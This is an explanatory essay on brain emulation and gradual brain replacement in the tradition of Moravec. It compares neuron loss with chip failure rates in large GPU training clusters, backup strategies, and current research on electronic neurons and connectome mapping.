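Brains also seem to have capacity to spare. The normal Danish adults in Pakkenberg and Gundersen's study had from 14.7 to 32 billion neocortical neurons, so some people managed with fewer than half as many as others. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues cite a Brazilian study in which 22 per cent of the 665 people with normal cognition had enough damage for a pathologist to diagnose a brain disease, most often Alzheimer's. People with Parkinson's disease typically notice trouble with movement only after a large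 share of the neurons that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits have died.

After a sudden loss of neurons, surviving regions can take over some of the lost functions by changing their connections, an ability called plasticity. Many stroke patients regain some speech or movement over the following months. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere in children with severe epilepsy. Most of the children can walk afterwards and many can talk, though they usually have a weak hand and lose half their field of vision. Adults recover much less from damage on that scale.

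Plasticity restores abilities better than it restores memories. After an injury, a patient may find a new way to talk, but practice won't bring back a memory that existed only in the dead tissue. A doctor may reasonably call this a good recovery, but a patient who wants their own pattern to continue has permanently lost part of it.

### Injury, disease, age and space

Moravec's premise about narrow limits holds for sudden injury, though he didn't mention it. Sudden injury is one danger among many for people with ordinary lifespans, but it would become the main one for anybody who stopped ageing. In 1973, accidents, suicide and homicide killed 78 in every 100,000 Americans. Freitas calculated that if these were the only causes of death, the maximum lifespan would be nearly 1,300 years. That figure is actually the average lifespan at a constant risk, and some people would die in their first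 decade.

Disease can also destroy far more neurons than a brain can cope with losing. Alzheimer's can destroy as many as 90% of the neurons in affected areas. But many people never get Alzheimer's, so it is evidence that brains can suffer such damage, not that they always do.

Moravec was right that brains deteriorate with age, and nobody has prevented it. He had less reason to say that this would happen "even in an optimal physical environment", because no one knows what the optimal environment for a neuron is, and transplanted mouse neurons fared better in rats than in mice. Ageing also affects connections before it kills many cells, so someone who waited for grey matter to fail before replacing it, as in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, would be starting late.

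A spacecraft can supply air, pressure and warmth, but it can't easily keep out cosmic rays, which include heavy, fast-moving atomic nuclei. An instrument that travelled to Mars with the Curiosity rover in 2011 and 2012 recorded about 1.8 millisieverts of radiation a day, most of what a person on Earth typically gets from natural sources in a year. In 2015 Charles Limoli's laboratory at the University of California, Irvine, exposed mice to charged particles like those in cosmic rays. Six weeks later the mice had fewer dendritic spines and were worse at noticing new or moved objects. They received the dose within minutes, whereas an astronaut would absorb it over months. But in 2019 the group also found problems with learning and memory after six months of low-level neutron radiation. These experiments support Moravec's complaint about biology in space, although the mice survived, with damage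 to the connections between neurons and to their behaviour. There is little evidence on people, because no astronaut has spent two weeks beyond the Earth's magnetic field.

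## Would machine hardware last longer than a brain?

A computer chip that runs day and night usually fails within several years, while most human brains work for decades. But engineers can copy the information in a machine, so a program can outlast every piece of hardware it has run on. An emulated mind's lifespan would depend mainly on whether anything could destroy all its copies at once.

### How chips fail

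Chips wear out even though they have no moving parts. Electric current gradually pushes metal atoms along a chip's thinnest wires until a wire breaks or touches its neighbour, and heat speeds this up. The insulation inside transistors degrades too. Flash memory, which most computers use for long-term storage, can be rewritten only a limited number of times.

Radiation can cause errors without damaging the hardware. A common type of memory stores each bit, a 0 or a 1, as an electric charge, and a passing particle can disturb the charge enough to change the bit, which engineers call a bit flip. The memory still works normally afterwards but holds the wrong value. Bits flip on the ground as well as in space, because cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce showers of neutrons that reach the ground.

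Silent data corruption would be more worrying for an emulated mind. *TrainSDC* (2026) defines it as a hardware fault producing a wrong result without setting off an alarm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists radiation as one source. In large computing jobs, according to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cause is usually a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after enough stress over the hardware's life. A chip can therefore pass every test when new and start to miscalculate later.

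### Failure rates in large clusters

The best public evidence comes from companies that train large language models, programs that learn to predict text. These companies run thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once, on a single training job for weeks. An emulated mind would also be one long calculation, possibly spread over many chips.

Meta trained its model Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. Over 54 days the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the stops. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' memory another 72, while Meta attributed six to silent data corruption. The 419 stops work out to about one for every six years of running time on a single GPU. The job's speed also varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day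 because midday heat affected the chips.

Newer hardware has not been clearly more reliable. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) lists 17 failures in 55 days among 504 of Nvidia's more recent B200 GPUs, or one for every four and a half years of running time per GPU. But 17 is a small sample, and the two companies counted failures differently. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which averaged 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, or one about every 14 months per server. Memory had become the leading cause. According to *Leto* (2026), uncorrectable memory errors in one production study were 3.2 times as frequent on H100 GPUs as on the older A100s, possibly because the H100s had more memory.

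Many of these failures leave the hardware usable. *Leto* reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large jobs by restarting on the same machines, and that restarting was enough for 73% of failures in a separate study of 256 GPUs. Faults also tend to concentrate in a few machines. Three of the 63 servers that Lablup studied accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

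A GPU is better compared to a whole brain than to a single neuron. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, close to the brain's 86 billion neurons, although a transistor does far less than a neuron. Individual transistors are extremely reliable, but a brain copes with losing parts much better than a group of GPUs does. The GPUs training Llama 3 ran in sync, so one failure could force all of them to restart, whereas a person can lose neurons for decades without blacking out. An emulated mind that ran the same way on as many GPUs would stop about every three hours.

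### Voyager 1

In 1978 Moravec described small space probes as "unimpaired by vacuum, radiation and temperature extremes". Voyager 1, which NASA launched in September 1977, has been a long test of that claim.

In November 2023 the probe began sending unreadable data. NASA's engineers received a copy of its memory the following March and used it to work out that one failed chip had corrupted about 3% of the memory in the computer that packages the probe's data. They thought that either a particle had hit the chip or it had worn out after 46 years.

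The probe was about 24 billion kilometres away, so nobody could replace the chip. No free stretch of memory was big enough for the lost code, so the engineers split it into sections, stored these in different places and corrected the references between them so the program would still work. They sent the first section on April 18, 2024. Radio signals take 22 and a half hours each way, so they had to wait two days to learn that it worked. By June all four of the probe's remaining science instruments were sending usable data again.

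Voyager 1 was therefore impaired, even though it carries heaters and its designers shielded its electronics against the radiation around Jupiter. A human brain without life support would still have died within minutes, so a weaker form of Moravec's comparison holds. He also knew that machines break. In the same essay he imagined robot factories in the asteroids that recycle broken machines, and he expected the robot population to grow as long as the factories built robots faster than the robots wore out.

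The repair supports Moravec's argument better than the probe's durability does. NASA still had the lost code on Earth and could put exactly the same instructions in a new place, whereas a stroke patient cannot recover a memory that existed only in the dead tissue.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from unreliable components. The simplest method is to give three copies of a component the same input and let a voting device pass on the majority's answer. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the majority is wrong with probability

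3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.01, this comes to 0.000298, so a single component makes about 34 errors for every one that gets past the vote.

But the voting device can fail too, and nothing checks its answer. Von Neumann avoided relying on any single device. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and each component with a bank of components. After every step, a bank of voting devices takes wires from the bundle in random groups of three and passes on the majority signal in each group. If only a few wires are wrong, this usually corrects their errors before they can build up.

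He calculated how much duplication this would take if each device failed once in 200 operations. With 1,000 wires in a bundle, the result was still wrong nearly 3% of the time, but with 10,000 it was wrong about once in six billion operations.

The method requires fairly reliable parts, because repeated voting cannot keep errors under control if a voting device errs more than one time in six. The errors must also be largely independent, since three chips with the same design flaw will give the same wrong answer. Neither requirement rules out living tissue. Von Neumann had nervous systems in mind as well as computers, and the brain's spare capacity suggests that it already relies on redundancy.

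Meta now uses whole replicas in a similar way. With about 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes, and restarting everything takes 10 minutes, which leaves 44% of the time for useful work. Salpekar and colleagues divided the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete replica of the model. If a GPU fails, only its group restarts and copies the current state from the other groups, which keep working. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%.

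### Error-correcting codes

Storing everything thousands of times would take a great deal of memory. Error-correcting codes protect stored data with only a few extra bits. A code that Richard Hamming published in 1950 protects four bits, here called A, B, C and D, with three check bits. The machine sets the first check bit so that it, A, B and D contain an even number of 1s between them. It sets the second in the same way for A, C and D, and the third for B, C and D.

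If A flips, the first and second checks fail and the third holds. No other single flip gives this result, so the machine flips A back. But if A and B both flip, their effects cancel out in the first check, while the second and third fail. An error in C alone gives the same result, so the machine flips C and ends up with three wrong bits.

The codes in server memory usually detect double errors as well, but they still have limits. Memory errors made up 38.9% of the failures in one set of ByteDance clusters, according to figures that Lablup reproduces. Such a code can keep a record intact for as long as someone maintains the hardware, whether the record holds memories or values. But it doesn't catch faulty arithmetic, so if a circuit adds two numbers wrongly, the memory stores the wrong sum.

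Engineers catch faulty arithmetic by repeating it. *Silent Data Corruption Protection through Efficient Task Replication* (2026) describes a scheme in which a computer does the whole calculation twice and compares the final results. If they differ, the computer searches its records of both runs for the steps that led to the disagreement and redoes only those.

When Google trained its first Gemini model, it expected silent corruption to affect the job every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023). For a later version, its system repeated only the steps with suspicious results, about 0.25% of the total. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that around 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption. That is about one step in 6,700, not counting any corruption that never looked suspicious.

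Tracking down a fault can take much longer. Meta traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven machines, and some of the investigations took days. Salpekar and colleagues report that in one case, 32 of the model's two trillion learned values had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Some errors fade as training continues, while others disrupt later steps and do lasting damage, according to *TrainSDC*. An emulated brain could have the same problem. A wrong signal might have no lasting effect, but a wrong connection strength could persist and affect everything the person learned afterwards. Meta could test its model on questions with known answers, but nobody has a similar set of answers for checking a person's memories.

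### Backups

In 1978 Moravec wrote that with enough backup copies on tape, "permanent death would be very unlikely". By 1989 he had changed "enough copies" to "enough widely dispersed copies", and dispersal matters more than the number of copies.

AI companies already protect their training jobs by saving the state of each job at intervals and going back to the last save after a failure. *AIReSim* (2026) describes this technique, called checkpointing, as the usual remedy. The job loses whatever it did after the save. Moravec likewise accepted that a restored person would lack any experiences since the copy, though whether that would be the same person is a separate question.

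Suppose three data centres each hold one copy of someone's mind. Every copy has a 1% chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others, and at the end of each year the owners replace any that are missing. The person is gone for good only if all three copies fail in the same year, which has a probability of

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001.

At that rate, the expected time until permanent loss is a million years. Most of this comes from replacing lost copies each year. Without replacements, the last of the three copies would survive only about 183 years on average.

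If there is also a 0.0001 chance each year of a common-cause failure, a single event that destroys all the copies, the total risk rises from 0.000001 to about 0.000101 a year. The expected time until all the copies are lost falls to about 9,900 years.

| Copies | Expected years with independent losses only | Expected years with the common cause added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 99 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
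| 3 | 1,000,000 | 9,900 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |

A fourth copy adds only about a century to the expected time. Halving the risk of the common cause would increase it far more, to about 19,600 years with three copies.

The expected 9,900 years is only an average. If the risk stayed constant, about 1% of the people with this arrangement would be lost in the first century and half within about 6,900 years. The probabilities behind these figures are made up for illustration. Nobody has yet seen how well people can preserve a digital record for even a hundred years, because the first computers to keep their programs in electronic memory date from 1948.

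The calculation also assumes that the owners notice when a copy goes bad. If they don't, they may use the corrupted copy to replace another and spread the damage.

### What could destroy every copy

Some events could reach copies on different continents:

- Copies that run the same software share its bugs. Salpekar and colleagues describe a bug in the built-in software of storage drives that left an increasing number of them unable to accept new data. A flaw in the emulation program itself would affect every copy of the person.
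- An attacker who steals an administrator's password may be able to erase the backups along with the running copy.
- A power cut need not erase stored data, but it stops every running copy on the same grid. Large computing jobs can even contribute to the problem. While training Llama 3, Meta found that its GPUs could all change their power use at once, causing swings of tens of megawatts that strained the grid.
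- The people who maintain the copies may go bankrupt, lose interest or lose the ability to make compatible hardware. The example's million years would then shrink towards 183. Voyager 1 had the same weakness, because its repair depended on a team who still understood a computer from the 1970s.
- An owner, court or government could order the deletion of every copy. Keeping them far apart does little good if everyone who holds one obeys the same authority.

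Copies that communicate are also not fully independent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports that machines in a large training job constantly exchange results, which spreads one machine's errors to the others. Keeping a copy offline protects it from such errors and from most attackers, but an owner who updates it only once a year could lose up to a year of memories.

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by using different suppliers, software and operators for each backup. This is harder for a mind, because every version has to produce the same person. Two independently written emulation programs might not share a bug, but somebody would have to show that they ran the mind the same way.

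### Mortal and immortal computation

Backups work only if people can read a mind out of one machine and run it on another. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, calls a computation with this property immortal. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between its units. In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton wrote that a digital network can survive the total destruction of its hardware as long as someone keeps a record of those strengths.

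A mortal computation ends when its hardware does. Hinton introduced the term in 2022 for systems that learn to exploit the peculiarities of one device. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) uses the concept in an argument about consciousness, and quotes a passage saying that the values such systems learn "are only useful for that specific hardware instance".

Hinton thinks brains are mortal in this sense. Learning relies on the particular properties of each person's neurons, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in anyone else's brain. People have to pass on knowledge by teaching, which Hinton called "a slow and painful process" in the abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

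Making a computation immortal takes energy. As Hinton (2023) explained in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing to run exactly the same model on different machines. No two chips are identical, so their circuits represent 0 and 1 with voltages far enough apart that small differences cannot turn a 0 into a 1. Digital computers also store each number as a string of bits, and multiplying two 16-bit numbers in the ordinary way takes hundreds of one-bit operations.

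An analog device can do the same multiplication with a single component. The current through the component equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. If many components feed into one wire, their currents add up automatically. The conductances will never be exactly as designed, but a system that learns on the device can adjust to them, so what it learns will suit only that device.

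In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, Hinton compared the roughly one megawatt that a large digital system uses with about 30 watts for a brain. These figures are rough, but they imply a ratio of more than 30,000 to one. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt costs about $876,000 a year and 30 watts about $26. Brains show that such savings are possible, but engineers have not yet matched them. Hinton spent his last couple of years at Google trying to run language models on low-power analog hardware and never got it to work.

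In 1978 Moravec expected machines to be more energy-efficient than brains. He wrote that Josephson junctions, superconducting switches that work near absolute zero, used 1,000 times less energy per switching operation than neurons. This compares one switch with one neuron, and leaves out refrigeration and the many switches a machine might need to imitate a single neuron.

The energy cost comes mainly from running a mind, because a stored copy needs hardly any power. Someone could therefore afford to store a dozen backups but struggle to pay for running even one of them.

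The kind of hardware also affects what a patient gets from gradual replacement. If an engineer replaced a worm's neurons with analog parts, the new nervous system might be tough, repairable and use little power. But if the rest of the system had adapted to quirks in those parts, a list of connection strengths would not be enough to restart the worm elsewhere. Moravec's surgeon avoids this problem by writing a program, which the patient can copy but which may need far more power. The difference is partly in how hard copying is, since an engineer could in principle measure every quirk of an analog device and simulate it on a digital computer. A whole brain emulation would require the same kind of measurement for billions of living neurons.

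## How would a brain be replaced piece by piece, and how much can be done today?

Nobody has replaced part of a working brain with a machine that does exactly what that part did. Researchers have wired electronic neurons into small circuits from lobsters, and they have mapped the whole central nervous system of a fruit fly. Moravec's surgeon would have to combine both in a living person, accurately enough to preserve that person's memories.

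### The surgeon's procedure

In the 1989 version of the scene, the patient lies awake with only the skull anaesthetised. The robot surgeon places a hand covered in microscopic instruments on the surface of the brain. Magnetic resonance measurements produce a three-dimensional chemical map of the top few millimetres, while antennas pick up the pulses passing between neurons. The surgeon uses these readings and a thorough general knowledge of brains to write a program that imitates the top layer of tissue, then starts it on a computer beside the table.

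The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, so its outputs should match. A screen highlights any differences, and the surgeon adjusts the program until they almost disappear. The patient then gets a button. While it is pressed, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the neurons nearby and feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain. The patient presses and releases it a few times and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the tissue and sucks it out. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out the hand, the old body dies, and the program wakes up in a new one.

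In Moravec's 1986 version, the surgeon works on clumps of about 100 neurons. Fine connections carry each clump's inputs to the computer, and tiny relays around its edges let the button switch between the clump and the program. The surgeon occasionally merges several programs into a more efficient one. The 1989 version needs no relays because the electrodes do the switching.

Later writers called this the Moravec procedure. Strout (1994), in *Uploading by the Moravec Procedure*, described the surgeon as having billions of microscopic fingers and called the procedure a neat idea, but added that "the complications here boggle the mind".

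Replacing the brain in thin layers is complicated because neurons don't fit into them. Many large cells in the cortex have their bodies deep down and branches that reach almost to the surface, so removing the top layer would cut the branches off cells the surgeon hadn't reached yet. The program would have to imitate the missing branches and feed the right currents into the rest of each cell. Clumps have a similar problem at their edges. A cortical neuron receives thousands of synapses, so a clump of 100 would have hundreds of thousands, many from cells outside the clump.

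The push button is also a weak test when the program replaces only a hundred neurons. That is about a billionth of the brain, and people lose that many without noticing. If the program sent no signals at all, the patient would probably still feel no difference. The comparison on the surgeon's screen is the better test. The button would be more informative for a whole layer, since a patient would notice if a large area of visual cortex stopped firing.

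The size of the pieces also affects how long the operation takes. To replace 86 billion neurons in ten years, the surgeon would have to average

86 × 10⁹ ÷ (3.16 × 10⁸ seconds) ≈ 270 neurons per second.

That is nearly three clumps a second. If the surgeon did one clump at a time and the patient took a minute to test each, the operation would last about 1,600 years. Testing whole layers would be much quicker. If each layer were half a millimetre thick and the hand went down ten centimetres, there would be only 200, but the average layer would contain some 430 million neurons, and the program would have to get them all right at once.

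### What each step assumes

| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Scan | Instruments at the surface can read the chemistry and every pulse in the living tissue below without harming it |
| Model | Those readings are enough to predict what the cells will do in situations the surgeon hasn't observed |
| Compare | A short comparison of pulses would reveal every important error |
| Push button | Electrodes can reach the right cells as precisely as the old synapses did, and the patient would notice a fault |
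| Connect | The links stay reliable, and the program reproduces everything the tissue did for its neighbours |
| Remove | The surgeon can cut out cells without damaging the ones underneath or their blood supply |
| Repeat | Small errors do not build up over the whole brain |

The comparison step could miss a failure to learn. Some changes in synapses take hours or days, so a program could match the tissue perfectly for ten minutes and still be unable to form a lasting memory. The surgeon could detect this only by watching for much longer or by knowing the rules of learning in advance.

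Errors would also be hard to avoid at this scale. If the surgeon got 99.99% of the clumps right, about 86,000 would be wrong. Brains cope well with scattered losses, but a faulty program might send wrong signals, which could do more harm than sending none.

Even if every step worked, that would show only that the new system behaves like the old brain, not whether it is conscious.

### The callosum cable and the lifelong mimic

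Moravec's 1986 essay also offers two options for people who want neither the operation nor the instant scan. One is the computer that learns from the brain through the cut corpus callosum. He chose the corpus callosum because surgeons had found that cutting it relieved some forms of epilepsy with surprisingly few side effects, though careful tests did find some. Patients who read the word "brush" could pick out a brush with the right hand but not the left, because the left half of the brain handles language and controls the right hand.

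The callosum has fibres running to every part of the cortex, so it is a good place to monitor it. But a computer connected there would pick up only what one half of the cortex sends to the other. It might never record a memory that the owner didn't recall while the computer was connected. The cerebellum, which contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons, has no fibres in the callosum.

In the other option, which needs no surgery, a person wears a small computer, perhaps as a pair of glasses, through the prime of life. It starts with a program for human minds in general and details of the wearer's genes and history. By watching and listening, it learns to predict everything the wearer does, until it can fool the wearer's friends on the phone. When the wearer dies, someone installs it in a mechanical body and it carries on the wearer's life.

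Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make a distinction that applies well to this mimic. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could copy the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing.

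Moravec's mimic would have far more to learn from than a diary, and he suggested that it might also monitor brainwaves. But it would still have to guess at whatever the wearer never expressed. If a person is a pattern and process in the head, a convincing imitation over the phone is poor evidence that the pattern has survived.

### The retina estimate

Moravec's estimate of ten trillion instructions per second for the brain starts from a million ganglion cells in the retina, with ten results a second from each and 100 instructions per result:

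10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The factor of 10,000 by which Moravec scaled this up is the least certain part. It was a compromise between 1,000, based on the number of neurons, and 100,000, based on volume, so he could have defended anything from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives an estimate ten times higher, at 10¹⁴, because Moravec scaled by volume alone. He checked it against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction.

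He expected hardware this powerful to appear in cheap machines in the 2020s, which was a good forecast. In 2025 a graphics card with a list price of about $2,000 could do roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations a second.

Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴ instructions per second is for a machine that does the brain's work, but the surgeon has to copy a particular brain. The figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the 100 billion neurons he assumed in 1998. He admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His figure assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of about a thousand neurons. The surgeon could eventually switch to such programs, as in the 1986 version, but would first have to match the signals at every boundary with living tissue.

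Later figures based on simulating individual neurons are much higher than Moravec's. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations a second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. A whole mouse brain would then need about 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is Moravec's estimate for a human brain. With the same requirements per neuron, a human brain would need 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 to 3,000 times his figure. It would also need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory, while Moravec allowed 0.1 petabytes, or one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses.

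According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory and the links between chips now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. One of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips can calculate fast enough to simulate a mouse brain, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the simulation needs one or two terabytes. Researchers have run simulations close to the size of a human brain on large clusters, but with simplified neurons and wiring that wasn't copied from any particular person's brain.

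### How complicated is one neuron?

These estimates depend on how much of a neuron's behaviour the program has to reproduce. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) looked for the smallest artificial network that could imitate a neuron. They started with the integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simple model that adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit could imitate it almost perfectly.

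They then tried a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites, the fibres that receive most of its inputs. The network had to predict from the timing of these inputs whether the cell would fire in each millisecond. This took seven layers with 128 channels each, or almost 900 units. The final version of the paper, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports a total of about 1,000 artificial neurons in most of the networks.

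Much of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let through more or less current depending on the local voltage, so the effect of one synapse depends on the activity of nearby synapses. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

London told Quanta Magazine that this doesn't make a neuron 1,000 times as complicated as an artificial one, because nobody knows how complexity relates to the number of layers. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out that the team imitated a computer model of a neuron, since nobody can record all the inputs and outputs of a real one. The real cell may well be more complicated than the model.

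The result only partly supports Moravec. His 1978 calculation treated neurons as switches, and they are clearly more complex than that. But the artificial network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed model, which supports his idea that an efficient program could replace a full simulation of the chemistry. The network might still not be accurate enough for the surgeon. Given two random milliseconds, one with a pulse and one without, it assigned a higher probability to the one with the pulse 99.1% of the time. A cell that fires once a second is silent for 999 milliseconds out of 1,000, so even a false-alarm rate of 0.2% would add about two false pulses a second.

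### Electronic neurons in lobsters

Researchers have come closest to Moravec's procedure in living tissue with a circuit that pumps food out of a lobster's stomach. The circuit has on the order of ten neurons (Abarbanel, 2000, *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*). Each neuron fires irregularly on its own, but together they produce a steady rhythm.

Earlier work had shown that living neurons respond to artificial ones. In *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons*, Renaud-LeMasson, LeMasson and colleagues connected computer-model neurons to a biological network in real time. In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory rhythms*, Szucs, Varona and colleagues (2000) built an analog electronic neuron that imitated the firing of the lobster's cells, and connected it to those cells in both directions through an adjustable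 artificial synapse.

In the main test, described in a press release from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD, 1999), the team removed crucial neurons from the circuit, which upset its rhythm, and then restored the rhythm by adding the electronic neuron. "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it," said the physicist Henry Abarbanel. The team planned to replace each neuron in turn, which would have been a small version of gradual replacement. The 2000 paper describes circuits in which living and electronic neurons worked together.

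The surgeon's task would be harder than the lobster experiment, which restored a rhythm but not the exact signals of the missing cells. The electronic neuron restored the rhythm whether its own firing was regular or irregular, so the circuit evidently tolerates quite different replacements. This is encouraging for doctors who want to repair a circuit, but less useful to someone who wants their own pattern to continue, because a replacement could do the old part's job well without behaving like it.

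In *Real-time interaction between a neuromorphic electronic circuit and the spinal cord*, Jung, Brauer and Abbas report a similar result with a vertebrate. They linked a chip that imitated the movement circuits of the spinal cord to the isolated cord of a lamprey, an eel-like fish. When signals ran both ways, the chip and the cord settled into a stable, lasting rhythm.

### Solid-state neurons and memory prostheses

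Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal solid state neurons*, tried to copy cells much more closely. They recorded rat neurons from the hippocampus and from the network that controls breathing, and used the recordings to estimate the properties of the cells' ion channels, the pores that produce a neuron's electrical signals. Then they set up analog circuits with the same properties. The circuits responded to a wide range of injected currents almost exactly as the living cells did.

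Each circuit used about 140 nanowatts, so 86 billion of them, one for each neuron in a human brain, would need about 12 kilowatts, not counting the connections between them. But the circuits copied only how a cell fires in response to current injected through an electrode, not its full tree of inputs. That current is much simpler than the input from thousands of synapses acting on different branches, where Beniaguev and colleagues found most of the complexity.

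The newest artificial neurons are mostly attempts to make cheaper and smaller computer parts. Many use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. The review *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a neuron made from one memristor, which fires when its input reaches a threshold, recovers within a millisecond and uses 10 femtojoules per pulse. In 2025 Jun Yao's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst built an artificial neuron that works at about 0.1 volts, close to the voltage of a real neuron's pulse, and connected it to living heart cells. They made its memristor with protein wires from bacteria, although Moravec thought building with protein ruled out many useful components.

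Most of these devices behave roughly like the integrate-and-fire neuron, which Beniaguev and colleagues could imitate with one hidden unit. They would make good parts for a brain-like computer, but nobody has shown that one can replace a particular person's pyramidal cell.

Memory prostheses are the closest thing to the surgeon's method in human patients. In 2018 Robert Hampson, Theodore Berger and their colleagues recorded neurons in two linked areas of the hippocampus while epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes there for medical reasons, memorised pictures. The team fitted a mathematical model that predicted activity in the second area from activity in the first. They used the model to identify the patterns that went with successful remembering in each patient, then stimulated the second area with those patterns. Memory scores rose by a little over a third.

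The team recorded neurons, modelled their activity and sent signals back into the brain, much as Moravec's surgeon does. But they recorded only a few neurons and removed none, and the stimulation helped a hippocampus that was still working. In 2011 the same groups had come nearer to replacement in rats, by impairing the hippocampus with a drug and then using stimulation to restore much of the rats' performance on a memory task. In both cases the prosthesis supplied a helpful pattern of signals at the right moment but did not store the memories.

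### Mapping the wiring

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes.

The first connectome, published in 1986, covered the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*. A connectome of the female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, followed in 2024. In September 2026, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues) mapped the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. The map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome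 of male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

At the same rate, a human brain would take about 23 million years of labour. But the cost per neuron is falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it was $16,500 for the worm and is about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. Even at $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion.

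The next large target is the mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging one would cost $200 million to $300 million and that having people correct the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better software has since made correction about as cheap as imaging. The largest detailed map of mouse brain so far covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain. Researchers have identified some 16,000 cells in it and fully checked 104.

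### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome shows which neurons connect and through how many synapses. To run it as a program, a modeller also needs to know how strong each synapse is, how long its signals take and how easily each neuron fires. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists these as missing from a connectome. Electron microscope images also reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses or which receptors and ion channels a cell has.

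Some signals don't follow the wiring. Neuropeptides, for example, are small signalling molecules that can spread through the tissue and change how whole circuits behave. Models usually leave them out, along with the glia. An emulation might be able to do without many of these details, but nobody yet knows which ones matter.

The worm C. elegans provides the clearest evidence that a complete wiring diagram would not be enough to emulate a human brain. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and now have about ten complete versions, from worms of both sexes and various ages, yet they still cannot emulate its 302 neurons. Computer models reproduce some of its movements, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, they can predict only seconds ahead, none includes neuropeptides, and much of the basic electrical data on the neurons is still missing.

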